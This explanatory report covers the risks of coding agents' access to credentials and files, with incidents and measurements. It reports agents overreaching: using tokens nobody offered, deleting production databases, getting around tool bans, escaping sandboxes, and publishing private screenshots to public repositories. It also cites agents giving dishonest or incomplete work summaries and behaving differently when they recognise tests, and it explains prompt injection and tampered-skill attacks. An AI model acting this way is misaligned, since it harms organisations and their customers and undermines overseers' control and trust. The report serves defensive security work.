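# Risks of giving a coding agent access to code and credentials: data leaks, malicious actions and reputational damage

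## What a coding agent is and what it can reach

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code and runs commands, over many steps, to complete a task that a person has set. Current examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Copilot cloud agent from the code-hosting service GitHub. Earlier AI coding assistants only produced text, so a programmer had to paste the code into a file and run it to see whether it worked. An agent can do these steps itself. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes a model that can answer with an action, such as writing a file or running a command in the user's own environment, and can then react to the output.

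Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent can run commands itself, so its bad answers may take effect without a person acting on them. Whoever gives an agent access therefore also decides what it could affect if it makes a mistake or is hijacked. An agent's *reach* is everything it could read, change, delete or publish with the files, tools and credentials available to it. Reach can be far larger than the task requires, and many organisations have never written it down.

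### The loop

A language model by itself only outputs text. An ordinary program around it, which Anthropic calls the "harness", sends the model the task, carries out whatever action the model's output specifies, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. If any still fail, it repeats the process. A single request can lead to dozens of actions, each depending on the result of the one before.

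A person who gives an agent a task has not seen the commands it will run, because the agent has not written them yet. The agent uses the results of failed actions as well as successful ones to choose its next step, so after an "access denied" message it may try to get in another way. Vyskočil and colleagues list this self-correction as both one of the main benefits of agents and one of the risks. They mention reports of agents that got around a ban on git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, by calling the same functions from a Python script.

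### Why an agent on a laptop has its user's access

Operating systems grant access by account. When a developer starts an agent in a terminal, the agent's commands run under the developer's account, and the computer treats them as if the developer had typed them, unless somebody has set up a further barrier. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Much of what a developer can do from the command line happens on other machines and depends on credentials, also called secrets. These are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them use a system. Each credential has a scope, which is the systems and actions it permits. To avoid retyping credentials, developers let their tools keep them on the laptop. For example, a cloud provider's command-line program saves a login session, a script reads a token from a settings file, and the terminal loads other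 tokens into environment variables, which are named values that any program started from that terminal can read.

A service that receives a token usually checks only that it is genuine, not who is using it or why. An agent that comes across a token while reading files therefore gains all the access the token grants, including access to systems that nobody mentioned in the task. Vyskočil and colleagues make the same point when they write that a coding agent on a personal laptop has "the same access permission as the user".

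### Approvals and sandboxes

Two kinds of control can change what a coding agent can usually reach. One is approval, a person's permission for an agent's action, given once or stored for later use. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent starts with permission only to read, and asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. In auto mode, which Anthropic now makes the default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews most actions in the person's place and blocks those it classes as unsafe.

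Approving a command does not limit what it can touch once it is running. A shell command that the user approves in manual mode can still write anywhere the user's account can. Anthropic also warns of "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely, and Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to give in to "allow all" eventually. The prediction is plausible, though neither source provides measurements.

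The other control is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses an agent can use. The operating system enforces these limits, whatever the model outputs. Default settings differ considerably between products. OpenAI ships Codex with network access off and a sandbox that typically confines it to the current project folder. The Copilot sandbox for the editor VS Code allows outbound network access by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and the University of Vermont's IT guidance, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, warns that the product comes with no file restrictions configured, which leaves protected data and authentication keys accessible to it.

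Even a working sandbox may offer only partial protection. Under Claude Code's defaults, as Anthropic described them in May 2026, sandboxed commands could write only to the working folder but could read almost the entire computer, including stored tokens. The sandbox's network limits guarded against those tokens being sent out by asking the user before the agent contacted a new domain. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because without network limits a hijacked agent could send private keys out, and without file limits it could alter the system to regain network access. Anthropic also notes that the sandbox applies only to commands, so the agent's built-in file tools and any connected outside tools run outside it. If the sandbox failed to start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands anyway.

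### Connected tools and other people's text

Besides working with files and running commands, an agent can use outside tools and data, such as a bug tracker, a customer database or a design program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting an agent to them. The connecting program, called an MCP server, often has its own credential for the service behind it, so the agent can act in that service even if the password isn't in its working folder. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats making a tool available and approving a particular use of it as separate decisions. An organisation that records only one of these decisions has an incomplete account of the agent's access.

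Connected tools also bring in text that strangers wrote. The model receives the user's request, files, web pages and comments on bug reports all as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions from the user. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A compromised agent is one whose actions an outsider directs, whether through prompt injection, tampered software or stolen access. The outsider can then use whatever the agent can reach.

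### How a CI runner differs

Agents also work on continuous integration (CI) runners, machines that automatically build, test or release software, often with their own credentials. A runner doesn't have a developer's home folder full of old logins, but usually nobody is watching it.

A coding agent's basic credential can be much narrower than a developer's. GitHub, for example, creates a new token at the start of each job. The token works only for the repository (the project's store of code) that contains the job, and it expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own machines. These restrictions reduce the damage a stolen token can do but don't eliminate it. GitHub's *Compromised runners* notes that an attacker can automate the use of a stolen job token within a fraction of a second, and the token can give the attacker the same power over the repository as a person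 with write access.

Most of the variation comes from credentials that people add. A job that publishes a package or updates a live website, for example, needs a secret that somebody has to supply. GitHub ranks the options for jobs that must reach a second repository: a deploy key, which opens one repository; an app token, which opens those an administrator has selected; and a classic personal access token, which opens every repository in every organisation its owner can access, along with the owner's private projects. A runner with a classic token can reach about as much code as the developer's laptop can. Runners that an organisation operates itself can reach more. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, warns that these runners usually connect to internal networks and may keep credentials from earlier jobs.

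Vendor-hosted agents tend to have narrow access. Copilot cloud agent can push changes to a single branch, a separate line of work within the repository, and GitHub requires a person to review and merge the result. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent runs, because a separate server attaches it to each request. It is therefore hard to judge what an agent on a CI runner can reach without checking which secrets that runner receives.

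### Taking the inventory

The first step, before choosing any settings for a coding agent, is to take stock of the accounts and keys that programs use. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for detecting exposed secrets, asks three questions about them in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that make a good start: which ones exist, who owns them, and what can they access?

1. **Place.** Name the machine and the user account under which the agent runs. Make a separate inventory for every place it runs, CI runners included.
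2. **Files.** List the folders that the account can read and, separately, those it can write to. Include other projects, shared drives and the home folder.
3. **Environment variables.** List the ones present in a session started the way the agent starts it, since a terminal and a runner may load different sets.
4. **Stored tokens.** Look in settings files, shell profiles, build outputs, editor configuration, tool caches and saved login sessions. Include MCP configuration files, where GitGuardian found thousands of secrets, and the agent's own session records, which Claude Code keeps as plain text. Write down each credential's name, location, owner and expiry date, and never its value.
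5. **Connected tools.** List every MCP server and extension, the account each one uses, and any stored approvals. A project's own MCP file is not enough to go on, because Anthropic lets Claude Code load servers from personal settings, online connectors and plugins as well.
6. **Network destinations.** List the addresses the agent can contact without asking, internal ones too. Broad entries deserve suspicion: Anthropic cautions that allowing the whole of github.com can open a path for sending data out.
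7. **Powers.** For each credential, write down what it can read, change, delete and publish.

The last step takes the longest. The answers have to come from the service that issued the credential, because a token's name shows only its original intended use. If nobody can establish the scope, it is safest to enter the widest scope the issuer offers. Besides tokens that can release software, the "Publish" column includes those that can email customers or make a repository public.

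Entries under "delete" need a note on whether anyone could reverse the deletion. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can undo local edits, but the snapshots do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. Microsoft says that stopping an agent does not undo completed commands or changes to outside services.

### What one theft turned up

Organisations rarely publish such inventories, and some of the best public evidence of what one would find comes from a malware attack. On 24 November 2025, self-spreading malware called Shai-Hulud 2 began to run on machines that installed tampered packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. GitGuardian had counted 754 infected packages by 26 November. The malware collected environment variables, searched the disk for secrets, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories, where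 GitGuardian could analyse it.

GitGuardian found 33,185 unique secrets in 294,842 places on the 6,943 machines in the data. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked when the company tested them. The number was probably higher on the day of the theft, because some owners had revoked their secrets (made them stop working) or rotated them (revoked and replaced them) before the test. About 30% of the machines held more than 10 secrets, and 5% held more than 100. CI runners made up 59% of the machines.

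GitGuardian also reports that each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, spread across settings files, shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. An inventory that lists one copy of a token may therefore miss others, and deleting that copy may not make the token safe. Revoking the token disables every copy at once.

The figure of eight may not describe copies on a single machine. GitGuardian's first analysis, in November 2025, gave it as an average number of locations without placing them all on one machine. The malware also duplicated some tokens, because when a victim had no GitHub access, it made the upload with a token stolen from an earlier victim. The per-machine counts are hard to reconcile with the total. If 5% of machines held over 100 secrets and another 25% held more than 10, the average must be at least seven or eight per machine, but 33,185 unique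 secrets over 6,943 machines is fewer than five. Some secrets must have been on several machines, or the per-machine figures include repeat copies.

A larger reason for caution is how machines entered the sample. Each had to install an infected npm package during a burst of activity that peaked within a morning, so machines that never handle JavaScript are missing. CI runners are probably over-represented, since many of them download packages afresh for every build and so had more chances to pick up a bad version. Organisations that wait some days before accepting new package versions would mostly have escaped, and they may well also leave fewer secrets on their machines. Even the share of runners depends on how it is counted. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* reported that another research team attributed 23% of some 24,000 uploaded files to developers'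 machines and the rest to CI runners and similar infrastructure.

Some errors also lower the count. GitGuardian considers its numbers very conservative because the malware did not look in editor caches or in the folders where agents keep their memory, and its disk search ran in only about two-thirds of cases. Nobody can say whether the numbers are too high or too low overall. The data are good evidence that machines with a hundred secrets exist and a good guide to where to look, but a poor basis for predicting what is on any particular laptop.

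### A token that permits more than its job

A count of secrets also doesn't show what each one can do. For example, an invented firm sells appointment software to dentists. It keeps a test copy and a production copy (the one customers use) as two environments on Railway, a real hosting company. A developer writes a script that restarts the test copy every night. The script needs a token, so the developer creates one, picks "No workspace" on the form because that works the first time, and saves it in a settings file. The script runs for a year without trouble, and everyone who remembers the token thinks of it as the restart token.

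Then the test database fills its disk, and the developer asks a coding agent to repair it. The agent's login has expired, so it searches for another and finds the restart token. It uses the token to request the deletion of what it has identified as the test database's storage, intending to create a fresh one, but the identifier in the request is for the production database's storage. Railway's system confirms that the token is genuine and that its owner may delete that storage, and deletes it.

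No one broke in and no check failed. The token was meant for restarting a test site, but only the developer knew that. Railway had a record of the token's scope, which is all a service can enforce. Railway's *Public API* lists the available scope levels, which make it easy to see the gap between what a token is for and what it allows.

| Credential | What it reaches | Could it delete the dentists' production data? |
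|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner may do, in every workspace | Yes |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment of one project | Not if it belongs to the test environment |
| OAuth grant (a login the user approves for an app) | The workspaces or projects the user selects | Only if the user has shared production with enough power |

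Choosing "No workspace" in Railway produces an account token, the broadest of the four kinds of credential, even though the label sounds restrictive. In *Access groups*, Railway tells customers to treat the next broadest, the workspace token, as equivalent to a workspace administrator's access. Railway describes the three kinds of token as differing in how much they cover. Only OAuth grants offer finer levels of permission (viewer, member and administrator).

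A real case close to this example occurred in April 2026, when an agent deleted the production data of a company called PocketOS using a Railway token with account-wide scope that it had found on the user's machine. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the event, Abdelwahab concedes that the sign-up flow did not make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest route through it gave the token far broader powers than the job required. Railway now holds data deleted by requests of this kind for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo the deletion.

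### Kinds of harm, and who is steering

An agent with this much reach can cause three kinds of harm. A data leak exposes private data to unauthorised people, by accident or by theft. Deliberately sending the data out is called exfiltration. Malicious or destructive actions change or destroy things, for example by deleting a database, sabotaging a release or attacking somebody else's system. Damage to the organisation covers lost customers, legal liability, costs and harm to reputation. It usually follows from a leak or a destructive action, and a single event can involve all three kinds of harm.

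In all of these cases, an agent that makes a mistake differs from one that is compromised. The dentists' agent made a mistake. While working on its user's task, it confused one identifier with another, after picking up a token that nobody had offered it. Taking an action that the user did not authorise in order to complete the task is called overreach. A compromised agent works towards an outsider's ends, and the outsider can look for the most valuable credential on the machine, try again after a failure, and take care not to be noticed. A mistake affects whatever happens to be within the agent's reach, and it is often obvious within minutes because something has stopped working.

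If an outsider had caused the deletion by planting an instruction in a bug report that the agent read, Railway would have received the same request with the same token. An investigator could not tell from Railway's log of the deletion whether the agent had followed such an instruction or acted without one. To find out, they would need the agent's own session record, especially what it read just before it acted.

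## How a coding agent comes to do harm

A coding agent usually does harm for one of four reasons: a mistaken belief about the system, overreach, prompt injection, or tampered software or configuration. The cause determines which precaution would work. At the dentists' software firm, a clearer name for the production database might have prevented the mistake, but it would only have helped an attacker find the database.

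### Mistaken beliefs

A coding agent gets all its information about a system from text, such as file names, settings and the output of commands. When the text is incomplete, the model assumes whatever is usually true of similar systems. These assumptions are usually right, which is why agents are useful on code they have never seen. Harm follows when an assumption is wrong and the agent runs a command that would have been sensible if the assumption were right. In the dentists' case, the identifier did not show that the storage belonged to production.

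The model may never receive the file containing the fact that would correct the mistake. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that large projects often don't fit in it. The program around the model therefore selects the material that looks most relevant, and may leave out an old note warning that two environments share a database. Errors also carry forward, because the model interprets each new result in light of what it has already written. A wrong assumption early in a session can persist through dozens of harmless commands before it leads to a damaging one.

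An agent's mistaken beliefs can also come from people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

### Overreach

An agent can overreach even when it understands the system well. Usually it meets an obstacle and causes harm by working around it. PocketOS is one example. In another, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes.

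Much of programming is getting past obstacles. If a package is missing or a file path is wrong, the right response is to try something else. Developers also train models partly by rewarding finished tasks, which reinforces whatever got the task finished. A refused login reaches the model as a line of text, much like any other error. "Permission denied" can mean that someone set up a file carelessly and the agent should fix it as part of the job, or that someone decided the agent should stay out. The wording is often identical, so the model has to infer which is meant. A second token on the disk then looks like the solution, and if the service accepts it, the agent continues the task.

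An agent acted on a mistaken belief if its user would have authorised the action had all the agent's assumptions about the system been true. If the user would not have authorised it even then, the agent overreached. Many incidents involve both. The dentists' agent overreached when it picked up the restart token, and it was mistaken about whose storage it was deleting.

Developers now test whether models obey restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes tests of whether the model respects an automatic reviewer, respects warnings, and leaves a honeypot (a deliberately planted temptation) alone when a hacking exercise gets difficult. The difficulty matters because an agent that can finish its task by the permitted route has little reason to look for another.

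How much an overreaching agent can do depends partly on when a person checks its work. Jha and colleagues define six levels of autonomy by what an agent may do without permission. At the level they call "tool-using agent", a person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. One level up, the person judges only the finished outcome, so any harm done with a borrowed credential has already happened. The same product can run at either level, so an organisation can tell little from its name about how closely the agent is supervised.

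### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in text that a coding agent may read, such as a code comment. When a user later gives the agent an unrelated task, the agent reads the planted text along the way and follows the instructions, so the outsider doesn't need a password. In the Cline case, text in a bug report was an early step towards a tampered release of a coding agent.

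Models are vulnerable to this because of how they receive text. In an ordinary database program, a programmer can send the command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command. A language model has no such separation. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the text that starts a coding session as

initial prompt = system prompt ⊕ skills and rules ⊕ user's prompt

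where ⊕ means joining the pieces end to end. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions. Everything the agent then reads joins the same sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it.

Developers add markers to the model's input to show where each piece of text came from, and they train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a file. But the markers are also just text, and the model learned the ranking from examples and follows it only most of the time. According to the website SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model, because nothing firmly separates instructions from other text.

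Even with better markers, a coding agent would still have to take some direction from the material it reads. A project's introductory file explains how to build the project, an error message suggests installing a newer library, and a bug report describes what the program should do instead. An agent that ignored all of this would be useless. The model therefore has to judge which suggestions serve the user's task, and a competent attacker writes a malicious suggestion that appears to serve it.

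Planted text can also affect later sessions. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, as Jha and colleagues describe, and an instruction saved in those notes can influence work on a different task weeks later, when nobody is looking at the original bug report.

### Tampered software, configuration and skills

An outsider can also tamper with something that the agent runs or loads. If it is a software package or a test file, the agent only has to install the package or run the tests, as its user asked, for the malicious code to run with the account's access. Some attackers have also used the agent's own abilities. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, a tampered package used coding agents already on victims' machines to search for secrets.

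Changes to a coding agent's configuration can cause harm by influencing how the model behaves. Many agents read an instruction file at the start of every session, so anyone who can edit that file can influence every task in the project. An attacker who tampers with the settings for connected tools can send the agent to a server they control.

Malicious skills are a newer route to harm. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. People share skills publicly, much as they share packages. In the sequence that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent's program places a skill's text between the developer's instructions and the user's. This makes it easier to attack an agent through a skill than through text planted in a bug report, because the skill is already among the agent's instructions. The scripts carry the same risks as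 an untrusted package, so a review that covers only the scripts or only the written instructions can miss an attack.

Researchers also keep disclosing flaws in the agent programs themselves, which vendors then patch. These flaws mostly make injection or tampering easier, for example by letting a harmful action past a check that should have stopped it.

### How the user's request changes the risk

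Zhu and colleagues measured how much a user's request affects what happens when an agent works in a tampered project. They took 20 real open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and added code that would send a fake secret to an outside address. They then ran Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on every combination of four tasks, four styles of wording the request, three sets of skills and rules for the agent, and two methods of hiding the malicious code. Across the 20 projects, this came to 1,920 runs, each in an isolated container with a dummy server standing in for the attacker's. An attack succeeded if the secret reached the server. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to judge from each session record whether the agent had flagged the code, warned the user or refused to run it.

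| Task | Where the malicious code was | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Set up the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

The paper calls this a 4.5-fold difference, but its figures give 5.3. The most dangerous request was one that sounds routine. An agent fixing a bug may run only a few of the tests and never start the malicious one, so the low rate for bug fixes doesn't show that the agent took more care.

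The agent seemed less alert to malicious code when running tests than when setting up the project. It read the poisoned file in 72% of test runs and 86% of set-up runs. Having read it, the agent raised the alarm in only 11% of the test runs, against 36% of the set-up runs. Zhu and colleagues think that an agent setting up a project treats the configuration file as something to inspect, while an agent running tests treats the test file as something to execute. That seems likely, although the malicious code was in a different kind of file in each case, which could account for some of the gap.

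The same breakdown implies that in about one in six of the successful attacks during test runs, the agent never read the malicious file. Starting the tests was enough to trigger the attack, so better judgement about suspicious text would not have helped an agent that hadn't read the file.

Wording had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests cut the odds of a successful attack by 29%, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 49%. The paper suggests two opposite explanations, that the agent explores more and so discovers the malicious code, or that it does less work and so never reaches it. The second fits the data better. The agent gave warnings slightly less often after short requests, and in the example the paper traces, it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six. Requests full of typing errors led to slightly more successful attacks and fewer warnings,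 but that difference could be chance.

Written security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. An organisation that relies on a line in an instruction file telling the agent to be careful should expect a similar result.

The study gave the agents full autonomy and did not test approvals, so the rates might be lower if a person read each command. The rates will also soon be out of date, since GPT-5.4 is from March 2026. The ordering of tasks by risk is more reliable, because running tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the most resistant combination.

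### Telling the causes apart afterwards

An investigator can often identify the cause by working backwards from the harmful action through the session record.

| Cause | What set it off | What the records tend to show |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | Missing, outdated or misleading information | An action that fits the task, aimed at the wrong thing, with the false assumption somewhere earlier |
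| Overreach | An obstacle | A failure or refusal, followed by a credential, route or workaround that nobody offered |
| Prompt injection | An outsider's text | A turn away from the task soon after the agent read outside material |
| Tampered software or configuration | A changed package, script, skill or settings file | Harm that matches no command the model wrote, or an odd instruction present from the start of the session |

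It makes sense to check for tampering first, because malicious code running under the user's account may be able to alter the session record. If it can, the record can't settle any other questions, and the logs of outside services are better evidence.

If an injection seems possible, the investigator can rerun the task in an isolated copy of the environment, several times with the suspicious text and several times without it, because a model's output varies from run to run. If the agent takes the harmful action in several of the runs with the text and in none of the runs without it, the text probably caused the action.

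The agent's explanation is weak evidence. When asked "why did you delete that?", a model writes a plausible answer, which may not match what produced the command. Summaries written during the work can also mislead. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's reading of Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its coding work 4.6% of the time in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI found its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Such an omission would remove the detail an investigator needs to identify overreach. The investigator should read the commands and their results, and use the summary as a guide to where to look.

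### Measured rates

Prompt injection has the most precise figures. In Anthropic's coding test, which made 200 attempts in each scenario, attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, from the same generation as Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, where the instructions are in outside material. Coding agents mostly face indirect attacks, which succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times the rate for direct attacks.

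The two companies ran different tests, so these numbers can't be used to rank their models. They do show that injection now usually fails, but a patient attacker can try many times. At a 0.41% success rate per try, 200 independent tries would give a 56% chance of at least one success. Real tries aren't independent. A setting that resists the first hundred variants will probably resist many of the rest, which lowers the chance, while an attacker who learns from each failure may raise it.

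Most figures for destructive actions compare one model with its predecessor. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A flag records behaviour that looked wrong in a simulation, so halving the flags would not necessarily halve the damage. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely to cause data loss, take excessive access or bypass controls in realistic work settings, which is the closest of these results to a test of unauthorised credential use. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those resembling agents' work, so the improvement seems to have lasted into the current models.

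Anthropic reports a similar trend for sandboxes, with Mythos 5.2 less likely to break out in controlled tests (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). The result is also relevant to ordinary users, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's safety tests cover injection, sandbox escapes and the publishing of harmful content to public package libraries (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

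A rate of harmful actions is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran on Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models and had deliberately left internet access on. The model's task was also to break into things, so the 21% rate doesn't estimate how often an agent fixing a web page would do the same. Organisations choosing an agent should ask the vendor for rates measured with the safeguards and permissions they will use.

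Models also increasingly recognise tests, which may make the results look better than they should. In one Anthropic audit, reviewers with tools for reading the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. If models behave better when they recognise a test, real rates of harm are higher than the published ones.

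### Ordinary error or misaligned aims

Some people who study these incidents consider overreach an ordinary error, in which the agent tries to do what its user wants but misjudges what that allows. Others think the model's aims are misaligned, because it gives finishing the task more weight than the limits its user and developer set.

Several facts point to ordinary error. An agent that overreaches typically gains nothing for itself and is working on the task it was given. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told the models that nothing around them was real and had assigned them to break into a simulated system. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found no other case as serious. All four incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner. That pattern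 looks more like a faulty set-up than a general disposition to break into systems, although the search could have missed cases that Claude tends to excuse, because it relied on Claude to judge Claude's transcripts.

Yet Anthropic judged the behaviour in those incidents misaligned. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but they discounted it and carried on recklessly. The UK exercises are harder to attribute to a faulty connection, because the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic also reported in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its researchers' analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

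If that last finding is right, it rules out the simplest form of the error view, in which the model doesn't detect that an action is off limits. It doesn't establish that the model has a hidden agenda. A model might detect that people usually forbid an action and still take it, because its training rewarded finishing tasks more consistently than it penalised forbidden actions. Readings of internal activity are also indirect evidence, and a pattern associated with wrongdoing might be active without affecting the model's decision. The most defensible reading is that in some cases of overreach, the model is still pursuing the user's goal but gives too little weight to the limits on how it may do so.

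Recent models seem to overreach less, but this doesn't settle whether overreach comes from error or from the models' aims. More capable models should make fewer errors of judgment, but better training of their aims would also reduce overreach. Mowshowitz argues that steady scores amount to a decline, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models advance. Concealment would be the strongest evidence against the error view. OpenAI's models increasingly omit known obstacles from their reports, which is worrying, though careless reporting could also explain it.

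The disagreement affects how much someone deciding on access can expect from instructions. If overreach is mostly error, clearer labels and explicit statements of what is off limits should prevent much of it. If the model can recognise a limit and cross it anyway, the important limits are those enforced by a credential's scope or a sandbox.

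## Data leaks

Some of the largest documented leaks involving coding agents happened without an attacker. An agent doing routine work put private data where anyone on the internet could read it, and the data often stayed there for months because nobody checked that location.

### Screenshots posted for reviewers

*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, reports that developers at more than 300 organisations left over 13,000 internal images open to the public in more than 900 GitHub repositories. Some showed customers' billing records, and others showed features weeks or months from release. Glow did not name the organisations, but they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a frontier AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company.

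In each case that Glow investigated, a developer made an ordinary request for an agent to change how something looked on screen and show reviewers the result. On GitHub, reviewers discuss a proposed change on a page called a pull request. A person can add images to that page in a web browser, but agents work from the command line, where GitHub offered no way to attach them. Some agents got round this by putting the screenshots in a public repository, where anyone could see them.

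Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory. It gave Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, a private repository containing a version of Minesweeper, and asked it to change the header's colour and show the result. The agent reasoned that GitHub fetches the images in a pull request anonymously, so a picture stored in the private repository would appear broken. It was also trying to keep everything except the game's web page out of that repository. It concluded that it had to host the two screenshots elsewhere, and created a new public repository for them.

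The agent's reasoning covered how the images would display but not who could see them. The agent could have saved the screenshots on the laptop and told the developer to attach them by hand. Few developers would knowingly have agreed to publish them, so this is a case of overreach, in which the agent responded to an obstacle with a workaround that nobody had suggested. Glow considers the reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations, but the test doesn't show how often agents do this. The restriction on the repository's contents also ruled out some of the more obvious places for the images.

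In one real case, at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to a billing screen created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted images of a utility company's billing records there. In another, at a financial services firm, the published files included an image of a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client and two walkthrough recordings of the console for moving money. A fraudster could learn a lot from those recordings even if they contained no password.

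Glow found that developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, an open-source program that puts screenshots online for reviewers. In several large companies, the agent discovered the program and started using it. A person can run gitshot too, so developers may have published some of the 13,000 images themselves.

At one software vendor, the workaround became routine. Agents serving several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of unreleased features. An agent that loads such a skill already has instructions to publish the images, so it can do so without first running into an obstacle and finding a way around it.

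### Why company checks missed them

In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. Security teams usually watch the company's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its official repositories. A developer's login often works for both the organisation and their personal account, so an agent can publish in the personal account with a credential it already has. The manufacturer's security team had not noticed the billing records, which were still online when Glow got in touch.

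Even in the right account, scanning tools would have had trouble finding the images, because most secret scanners search text and can't detect a customer's name in a picture. Some of the images were attached to releases (packaged versions of a project), which leaves the repository's ordinary file list looking empty. Glow recommends starting with the personal accounts of people who commit to the company's private repositories, including those who have left. Starting with the company's own pull requests may be quicker, because an agent had to link to an image there for reviewers to see it.

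GitHub's command-line tool can now attach images, according to *PixelLeak* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated. This removes the original obstacle, but a skill with instructions to use a public repository will keep causing leaks until somebody edits it. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Glow also wants security teams to control whether agents can work unattended. That would help if the supervisor noticed the word "public" in a command that the agent presented as a way to share screenshots.

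### Secrets in commits

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code. If a commit in a public repository contains a secret, such as a password or key, anyone can copy it, even after a later commit deletes it, because the original stays in the project's history. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before.

GitGuardian also found that, over the year, 3.2% of public commits listing Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall. The Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of all the commits it scanned and 0.9% of the leaks. Their leak rate climbed to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, then fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, roughly the same as the human rate.

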